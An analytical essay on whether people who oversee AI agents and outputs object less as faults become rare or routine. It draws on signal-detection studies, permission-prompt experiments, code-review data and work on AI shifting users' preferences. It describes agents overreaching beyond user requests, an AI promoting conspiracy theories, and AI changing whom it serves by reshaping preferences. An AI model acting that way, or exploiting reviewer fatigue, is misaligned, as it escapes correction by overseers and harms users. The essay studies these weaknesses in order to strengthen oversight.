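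People could miss more because their sensitivity has fallen or because their decision criterion has become stricter. The evaluator from the opening section, who objected to 60% of bad outputs and 5% of acceptable ones, shows why the difference matters. Suppose that her hit rate falls to 33%, and that 100 of every 10,000 outputs are bad:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bad outputs caught | Objections in all |
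|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 60 | 555 |
| With a stricter criterion | 33% | 1% | 1.89 | 33 | 132 |
| With lower sensitivity | 33% | 5% | 1.20 | 33 | 528 |

Using the formulas given earlier, if her false-alarm rate is 1%, her sensitivity is *z*(0.33) − *z*(0.01) = −0.44 + 2.33 = 1.89, almost unchanged, while her criterion *c* has risen from 0.70 to 1.38. If her false-alarm rate stays at 5%, her sensitivity falls to −0.44 + 1.64 = 1.20.

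She misses 67 bad outputs either way, but the remedies differ. If only her criterion has moved, she can return to catching 60% of bad outputs, with the original 495 false alarms, by objecting more readily. If her sensitivity has fallen to 1.20, catching 60% would mean objecting to about 17% of the acceptable outputs, or nearly 1,700 false alarms. Her manager is also more likely to overlook this more serious problem, because it reduces her objections only from 555 to 528, whereas the change in criterion reduces them to 132.

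Habituation to a particular fault could produce the last row of the table if it weakened the evaluator's reaction to that fault without changing her reactions to acceptable outputs. The moral repetition experiments can't show whether this happens, because participants rated only wrongdoings, not acceptable behaviour.

Rarity mostly changes people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The change in sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target is present, was too small to distinguish from zero. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies found bigger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons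 had usable data.

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. In the table, it cuts the evaluator's total mistakes from 535 to 166, because she makes 396 fewer false alarms and only 27 more misses. She would be right to make this change if a miss did no more harm than a false alarm. But the change does more harm than good once a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, as a missed gun surely is.

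Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. A leading theory therefore includes a second threshold, for how long a person looks before deciding that nothing is there. Someone who stops early will miss even an obvious target in the part they didn't search.

### Widening the category

People sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way, by objecting to more borderline cases. In Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), participants acted as reviewers on a research ethics board. They read 240 proposals for scientific studies, which other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical, and decided whether to allow each one. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start. Participants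 who kept seeing unethical proposals at the same rate did not.

Levari and colleagues found the same thing with simpler material. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue.

The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. The researchers tried these measures only with the dots, not with the ethics reviewers, who might have found it easier to stick to a moral rule than to a shade of blue because they could put the rule into words.

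Whether it is a mistake to widen a category depends on what the category is for. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't count jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. AI oversight has both kinds of standard. If an evaluator's job is to help a good model get better, it makes sense for her to complain about smaller faults as the large ones disappear. If her job is to apply a fixed rule about dangerous content, the rule should stay the same as the model improves.

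### What feedback changes

When bad cases became rare, ethics reviewers objected more and baggage screeners objected less. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference came from feedback, which the participants in Levari's experiments had not received. To test this, they had people judge whether dots were blue, 600 with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the color range, but only 10% of the rest did. Once blue dots became rare, people became less willing to call a dot blue if they got feedback, like the screeners, and more willing if they didn't, like the ethics reviewers. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed in either condition.

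The proposed explanation is that people can keep track of their answers or their mistakes, and that rarity affects the two differently. Suppose someone recognises 80% of blue dots and mistakenly calls 20% of the purple ones blue. This is what happens over 100 dots:

| Blue dots among the 100 | Times the person answers "blue" | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 26 | 2 | 18 |

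With feedback, the person learns that nine in ten of their mistakes are now false alarms, and becomes more reluctant to answer "blue". Without feedback, they may notice only that they are answering "blue" half as often as before. They could conclude that blue dots have become rare, or they could suspect that they have become too strict and relax their standard to compensate. This explanation is a plausible guess, because the experiment measured people's answers, not what they were keeping track of.

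In visual search, the effect of rarity also depends on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to look for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who got no feedback did not reliably miss more when Ts were rare, but they reported more Ts that weren't there.

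Feedback doesn't seem to make people better at seeing the difference. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* describes two experiments with 518 people in which feedback reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged. A criterion that people learn through feedback can also persist after the feedback stops. In Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. After a session with feedback in which melanomas were rare, people were less willing to say "melanoma" in their next session, even if they no longer got feedback or melanomas had become common. After a session with feedback in which half of the photographs showed melanomas, they were more willing to say it. The time between sessions made no significant difference. Sessions without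 feedback had little or no effect on the next one.

### Does expertise protect people?

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested whether people's ability to recognise blast cells depends on how often they see them. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. The researchers showed pictures of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, and cut the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% partway through.

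The professionals answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for the novices. But when they received feedback, they too became stricter as blast cells became rare. They shifted less than the novices did, perhaps because they started with firmer expectations. Experience within the profession made no clear difference. People who reviewed more than 1,000 blood samples a year shifted, and so did those who reviewed fewer than 500, though each group had only nine people.

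Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. In Wolfe's skin study, neither the novices nor the specialists widened their idea of a melanoma by more than chance would explain. The widening that Levari and colleagues found may therefore depend on the material. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it is strongest when there is no clear standard for the right answer, as with a shade of blue or the ethics of a proposal. Whether a suitcase contains a gun is a matter of fact, while cells fall somewhere in between because even specialists disagree about some of them.

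The professionals who began without feedback were already strict, although half of the first cells they saw were blast cells. They may have brought that caution from work where blast cells are uncommon. Other studies have found that people become stricter even without feedback if they know or learn that targets are rare. A developer who tells new evaluators that serious faults are rare may therefore make them more reluctant to object from the first output they read.

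### From dots and cells to AI outputs

The ethics proposals are the most similar of these materials to AI outputs. They were written texts that people judged on moral grounds, without being told whether their judgements were right. If evaluators behave the same way, they will start objecting to milder faults as a model's worst faults disappear. Objections would then fall more slowly than the faults did, and a developer who saw a steady level of objections could wrongly conclude that the model had not improved.

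Rarity can make people object less only when they judge one output at a time. An evaluator who has to choose the better of two answers must reject one of them, however rare bad answers are. Criterion shifts are therefore mainly a problem for flags, thumbs-down clicks and decisions about whether to let an agent act. Loss of sensitivity would also affect preference labels.

The kind of fault should matter too. Broken web addresses and wrong dates are clear-cut mistakes, so evaluators should be less inclined to widen their idea of a mistake when these become rare. "Condescending" and "manipulative" have no sharp boundary, so people may well apply them more broadly as clear cases become rarer.

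Feedback in AI oversight seldom resembles either laboratory condition. Most people who label preferences get none, and a developer who approves an agent's actions hears about more of the bad actions she approved than of the good ones she blocked. The explanation based on mistakes implies that this should make her more likely to object. But most of the actions she approves will turn out fine, which could teach her that problems are rare and make her less likely to object. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown. Feedback after every trial enlarges the shift. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that summaries at the end of a block of trials do the same, but all the evidence about summaries came from one publication.

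The experiments also showed the dots for only half a second and the cells for two, while an evaluator may spend minutes on an answer. In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, between 2 and 5% of the displays contained a target, and few studies went below 1%. The shift was larger when prevalence dropped further, but extending that pattern to a fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would be guesswork. The finding that people stop looking sooner when targets are rare may apply better to evaluators. Someone reading a long record of an agent's actions is searching for a rare target, much like a baggage screener, and after weeks of finding nothing she may no longer read to the end.

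When a fault is common, repetition and prevalence can both make people less likely to object to it. An evaluator who reads flattering answers all day may stop objecting to mild flattery because it no longer irritates her, or because it looks harmless beside the gushing kind. Habituation should also weaken her reaction to gushing flattery, whereas a change in what she compares answers with should mainly affect how she judges borderline ones.

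## Do people who check AI work object less as it becomes routine?

A developer who uses a coding agent all day may approve dozens of its actions, and someone who maintains a popular program may review hundreds of changes written by agents. Several studies from 2026 looked at how often such people object, and some examined whether they object less as the work becomes routine. The studies recorded behaviour, such as clicks, verdicts and comments, or asked people how they usually behave. None measured feelings, so a drop in objections doesn't necessarily mean that people feel less aversion.

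### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

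Most testers missed the command even early in the session, so habituation during the session explains only part of the failure. If everyone had been as alert as testers were near the start, about 179 people would have blocked the command instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Habituation matters slightly more late in a session, since about 95 in 100 testers missed the command after 50 prompts, compared with about 83 in 100 near the start.

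Some of the early misses may come from habits that the testers brought with them. Many had presumably clicked through permission prompts at work for months, which can't be detected by an experiment that only measures behavior within a session. Unlike developers working on their own files, the testers also had little reason to worry, because they would lose nothing if an agent deleted files in a vendor's test environment.

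Others may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Someone who can't tell what a command does can't react to its effects, even when fresh. Anthropic calls the commands in its experiment clearly dangerous, so misunderstanding probably explains fewer misses there than in ordinary use.

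People did much better in an experiment that described each action in everyday language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching ones. Some of their approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

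The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Yan's participants faced 18 prompts rather than 50 or more, and they could have blocked over a third of the actions, compared with a single dangerous command per session in Anthropic's study. Yan also found a reason to doubt that the number of prompts is the main problem. Another group wrote rules in advance about what the assistant could do, and mostly chose "ask me". They averaged about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the rule writers saw only the actions that their own rules left open, and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to that group.

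### How far the 5% can be trusted

The fall from 17% to 5% is the result in Anthropic's experiment that bears most directly on routine, but it is also the least certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If the command always appeared after half an hour, the testers who had seen 50 prompts by then would be those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point. The figures would then reflect a difference between careful and careless testers, rather than testers becoming less careful over time.

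Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 or more prompts. If there were 100, 5% would be five people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11%, so the decline would be fairly secure. If there were only 40, it would be two people, and the interval would extend to about 17%, the rate for early testers, so the decline would be less certain. It is less likely that the rate fell because the commands shown late were harder to recognise, since Anthropic's automated check judged the same commands and did equally well on those from long and short sessions.

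The experiment measured only a hit rate, so it can't show whether the testers' criterion became stricter or their sensitivity fell. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session. If that rate later fell to 0.5%, only their criterion would have changed. If it stayed at 3%, their sensitivity would have dropped from 0.93 to 0.24.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most permission prompts, would become the default on several of its plans. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers blocked only six of the 116 it let through, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

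Auto mode compares less favorably with careful reviewers. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The post calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The tester experiment sets a low standard because it compares the check with the average person clicking through prompts in a test environment.

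Outsiders have readily accepted the finding about human reviewers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". He wants independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode stops instructions hidden in web pages and files from hijacking the agent. An independent repeat of the tester experiment, with the dangerous command appearing at a random time, would still be useful.

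### Prompts and plans in everyday use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic; the earlier post gave 93%. A high approval rate alone can't show that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If ten prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who reads every one and never makes a mistake will approve 99%. A user who reads none of them and occasionally clicks the wrong button could have the same rate. The tester experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

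The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts a task, which is good evidence that they haven't become passive about everything the agent shows them. A plan is also easier to judge, because it describes in ordinary sentences how the agent intends to do what the user just asked for, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work with a line of code. But people can reject a plan because they want a different design or forgot to mention a requirement, which has little to do with danger, so plans may need changing far more often than commands need blocking. Both figures are also snapshots, so they don't show whether users once rejected more prompts, or whether they reject fewer plans as they gain experience.

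Many users have set up the agent to show fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An approval rate leaves out actions users allowed in advance, so it understates how much people let the agent do unchecked.

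Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that people let damaging actions through outside the laboratory too. The figures are weaker evidence that manual approval caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, they may have used the two modes for different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

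In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. Another said there were too many requests to go through. These people approve requests partly to cope with the volume, and may not have judged that the agent deserves trust.

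More than three-quarters of the developers also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never let an agent act as the system's administrator. If they are right, routine has made them careless mainly about ordinary requests, much as Rozin's medical students lost only some kinds of disgust. But people can easily overestimate how careful they are, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command of the kind that developers say they check.

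### Reviewers of AI-written code

Prompts ask about a single action while an agent is working. Code review comes later, when the agent submits a finished change, known as a pull request, for inclusion in a shared program. A reviewer can approve it, request changes or only leave comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in order, divided the 11,429 reviews into ten groups (deciles) by how much experience the reviewer had at the time, and compared the groups:

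| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22%, and requests for changes, the clearest objections, fell by half. Among reviews that reached a verdict, the share that approved the code rose from 71% to 88%.

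These are the two ends of the range, and the typical change was smaller. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. The typical person had written only 17 reviews, so the differences between tenths depend heavily on the busiest reviewers.

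Approval rates rose for the agents' code but fell for human-written code, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. To test for this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved the agents' code less often than the humans' (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for the agents' code was about ten percentage points higher.

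This comparison can't distinguish habituation from better agents, since either would raise approval only for AI-written code. It also doesn't explain why approval of human code fell. Developers may have increasingly given agents the easier jobs and kept the harder ones, which would raise approval of AI-written code and lower approval of human code without any change in the reviewers. The median size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, but size doesn't reliably indicate difficulty. The comparison also tracks groups of reviewers month by month, not individuals. Only 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, and too few of them had enough reviews in both periods to measure how individual reviewers changed.

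Yu and colleagues tried another way to test whether approval rose because the agents improved. If so, approval should depend on the date, whereas if reviewers became habituated, it should depend on how many reviews they had already done. For 343 reviewers, they estimated both effects at once. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for only 46%. But experience and the date always increase together, and their effects are hard to separate with 17 reviews. Approval would also rise with experience if reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more.

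The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers could still have been approving without thinking, because that interval includes the time a pull request spent waiting. A request left overnight and then approved in ten seconds would count as taking half a day. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time reading, which is plausible, but nobody measured the reading time.

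The paper argues for habituation mainly from reviewers' comments. According to the paper, reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). However, an approval usually requires less explanation than a request for changes, so approvals and comments would probably move in opposite directions whatever the cause. Reviewers would also have less to say if the agents made fewer mistakes.

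Comments are a poor measure of scrutiny. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) classified human comments from the same collection of pull requests. About 28% of comments on AI-written code were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Some of the drop in Yu and colleagues' study could therefore mean that reviewers gave fewer instructions, perhaps because the agents needed fewer.

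The most important gap is that Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved enough between January and July 2025, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Otherwise, they were letting through faults they would once have caught. Counting the bugs later found in the approved code would help settle this, but the data didn't include them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say they can't establish what caused the rise.

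### Fewer comments, but no vaguer

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) reported that average approval rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. The paper describes this as confirming the earlier finding, but it used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the earlier study, so it isn't an independent replication. Any peculiarity of those reviewers would affect both papers equally.

The new part of the paper analyzes what reviewers wrote. If people were growing careless, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive before their approval rates changed, which would give a manager an early warning. The researchers measured vocabulary variety in two ways, counted references to specific pieces of code, and recorded whether each comment asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures declined reliably with experience. Average comment length also barely changed,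 from 17.6 words at the beginning to 17.5 at the end.

Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were as specific as before. That would be surprising if reviewers were skimming every change a little more. It could mean that they approved some changes with little scrutiny and examined others properly, or that they had fewer faults to point out. The lack of change in specificity is limited evidence, because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which left little room for their style to deteriorate, and the change in approval was also small.

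The researchers did find a change when they used a more flexible method, which turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Reviewers' later comments differed from their own earlier ones by more than chance would predict, but different reviewers' comments changed in different directions. The change may have nothing to do with how carefully people reviewed, since someone who moves from reviewing a login page to reviewing a database will write about different things. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a change in the comments would usually come too late to warn of a change in approval.

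### Changes that nobody reviews

All of these figures describe people who did review something. In the larger collection that Duma and colleagues examined, 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests received no review, and AI tools alone reviewed many of the rest. People took part in reviewing only about 16%. This low figure mostly reflects projects where little review happens, rather than complacency about AI. In projects that contained both AI and human code, people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones.

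*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a longer period, up to mid-2026, in open-source projects for AI research and development. The review rate for changes without signs of AI use held steady at about 80%, and the rate for changes with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it came from people who submitted unusually large numbers of changes. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The average review rate can therefore fall a long way because a few people produce more than anyone can check, even if the typical reviewer is as careful as before.

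In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, developers said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI's code than from a person's if they still had doubts. Yu and colleagues' reviewers behaved similarly in January 2025, before the difference reversed. The survey relied on developers' beliefs about their own judgements, so it can't show whether they stay cautious through a long queue of reviews.

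### Approving more and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. On its own, the increase looks like the same loss of scrutiny that Yu and colleagues suspect in code reviewers.

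But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from an instruction until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching for signs of trouble. If so, counting only approvals would wrongly suggest that experienced users had stopped supervising.

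Part of the increase may follow automatically from the change of mode. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she lets it run freely, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Anthropic mentions two other explanations: experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The experienced users were also an unusual group. The analysis covered only people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

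The rise is also small in absolute terms. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Many interruptions are also not prompted by a suspected fault. When Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

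Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. Yu and colleagues lacked this kind of evidence.

Interrupting an AI is probably closer to a gut reaction than clicking on a prompt. Nobody asks the user to interrupt, so they first have to sense that something is wrong. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. To test that, researchers would need to know how many interruptions stopped a real mistake and how many mistakes the same users let through. Anthropic counted the interruptions but reported neither figure.

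## Is fading aversion a loss of judgement or a correction?

Suppose a company's evaluators object to 30% of a chatbot's replies in January but only 15% in June, although the chatbot hasn't changed. They may have learned that some of the replies they objected to were harmless, for example because the users who received lavish praise had done good work. They may have stopped noticing faults, because they read less closely or because familiar faults no longer provoke any feeling. Or their values may have changed, so that they still notice flattery but now think kindness matters more than candour.

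Fading aversion is a correction if the evaluators learned something. That correction may include trust calibration, adjusting one's scrutiny of a system to match its observed reliability. Fading aversion is a loss of judgement if the evaluators stopped noticing faults. If their values changed, it could be either, depending on whether the new values are better.

Asking the evaluators whether they are comfortable with the replies won't show which of the three cases applies, because they would be comfortable in all of them, just as both sides of the IVF debate expected people to get used to it. People can also feel good about a change for the worse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for it or against it.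 The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People whose model promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than the other group rated theirs, and reported more trust in AI.

### Telling the explanations apart

The company would learn more by having the evaluators judge January's 100 replies again in June, as long as someone had established independently which ones were faulty. Suppose that 10 contain factual errors, 10 flatter the user and 80 are acceptable. These invented results all show the same fall in objections:

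| | Objections to factual errors (of 10) | Objections to flattery (of 10) | Objections to acceptable replies (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| June, if they learned | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| June, if they stopped noticing | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| June, if their values changed | 8 | 0 | 7 | 15 |

Evaluators who learned have mostly stopped raising false alarms. The evaluators in each of the last two rows catch 8 of the 20 faults, so the overall hit rate can't distinguish inattention from changed values. The company has to look at each kind of fault separately. Even then, the evaluators in the last row could have habituated to flattery alone, just as Rozin's medical students lost only some kinds of disgust.

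The comparison is slightly different when a system improves. If a new version writes better code but gives the same legal advice as before, evaluators who track quality should accept more of its code but no more of its advice. Yu and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for their code reviewers because they had no measure of the code's quality.

Four other tests can help:

| Test | If they learned | If they stopped noticing | If their values changed |
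|---|---|---|---|
| Does scrutiny stay constant? | It may fall where the system has proved reliable | It may fall everywhere | Yes |
| Do fresh evaluators still object? | Yes, until they learn the same facts | Yes, and the experienced evaluators agree once they see the fault | Yes, even when both groups know the same facts |
| Do evaluators endorse the change after seeing its cause? | Yes | Usually not | Often |
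| Does aversion return after a break? | No | At least partly | Probably not |

None of these is decisive alone. Someone who has checked 500 weather summaries without finding a mistake is right to read the next one faster, so less scrutiny is a bad sign only where the system's record doesn't justify it. Constant scrutiny doesn't rule out habituation, since an evaluator can read every word of a flattering reply and feel nothing. Fresh evaluators may object only because they know less, as a visitor to an operating theatre might object to the first incision. Their objection is more informative to the company if they still hold it after talking with the experienced evaluators.

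The company could test endorsement by showing an evaluator her January objections and what has happened since. She could point to any evidence she had since seen that the praise was deserved. If she had only read another 2,000 flattering replies, she would have no such reason and might decide that her January reaction was better. An evaluator who has habituated to flattery would probably still call it a fault when asked directly, while one whose values had changed would agree that the reply was flattering but say she saw nothing wrong with it.

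A break is most useful when aversion has faded through habituation, since people's attention to security warnings partly recovered between days. But people can also forget what they learned, so aversion that returns after six months away could be a mistake they had already corrected.

### Whose standard should count?

If the evaluators' values changed, they can disagree with their earlier selves even when they agree on all the facts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how hard it is to choose between the earlier and later values. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making with a set of possible states of the world *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions lead to new states, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. The AI looks for the way of acting that earns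 the highest total reward.

The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states" that a person can be in, each with its own reward function:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

The rule *T* now also describes how the AI's actions change the person. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state.

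Suppose the AI acts three times, and either leaves Bob alone each time or shows him conspiracy theories each time. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
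| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Most people would side with Bob as he was at the start. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana, but no formula that uses only the numbers can favour both her and the earlier Bob.

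Always using the original standard has another drawback. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count and find problems with all of them. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This protects Bob, but it also means Diana gets no nudges. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no AI, so in both examples the AI does nothing. They conclude that developers may have to choose between great caution and judging for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

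A developer who trains a reward model on evaluators' choices faces the same problem. A developer who uses June's labels adopts June's standard, and if the chatbot changed that standard, the new reward model will reinforce the change. Keeping January's labels would preserve January's false alarms. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to letting Bob score everything at the end, because evaluators judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

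Adding −100 from one Bob to 100 from another assumes that both use the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is contested. The model's θ represents a cognitive state, which includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so learning, habituation and a change of values can all look like the same change in θ. The researchers think it would be strange to count a change of belief alone as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that current methods can reliably separate the two.

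That missing distinction may explain why people treat Bob and Diana differently. Bob presumably came to believe things that are false, while Diana found out how she feels after exercise. If so, facts can largely settle whether to trust the earlier or later self. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory, so a real Bob might change his mind again. But a reversal alone doesn't show which belief was right, since the models could move people in either direction. Facts also may not settle whether a chatbot should put kindness before candour.

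### The reversal test

People may also prefer a standard merely because they are used to it. In one study, economists asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose from six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

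Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. To detect the bias, they propose asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would also be bad to reduce it. Someone who says yes should explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

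Bostrom and Ord reason that when a quantity can take many values, only a few are local optima, meaning values from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising it would have bad consequences, but very few of them would want to lower it.

A manager who objects that evaluators have become more tolerant of flattery since January could ask whether less tolerance would have been better. If not, the manager should explain why January's standard was right. Evaluators who defend June's standard should answer the same question, since they may have become used to flattery by then. Users who found GPT-5 too cold could ask whether they would have wanted an even warmer GPT-4o.

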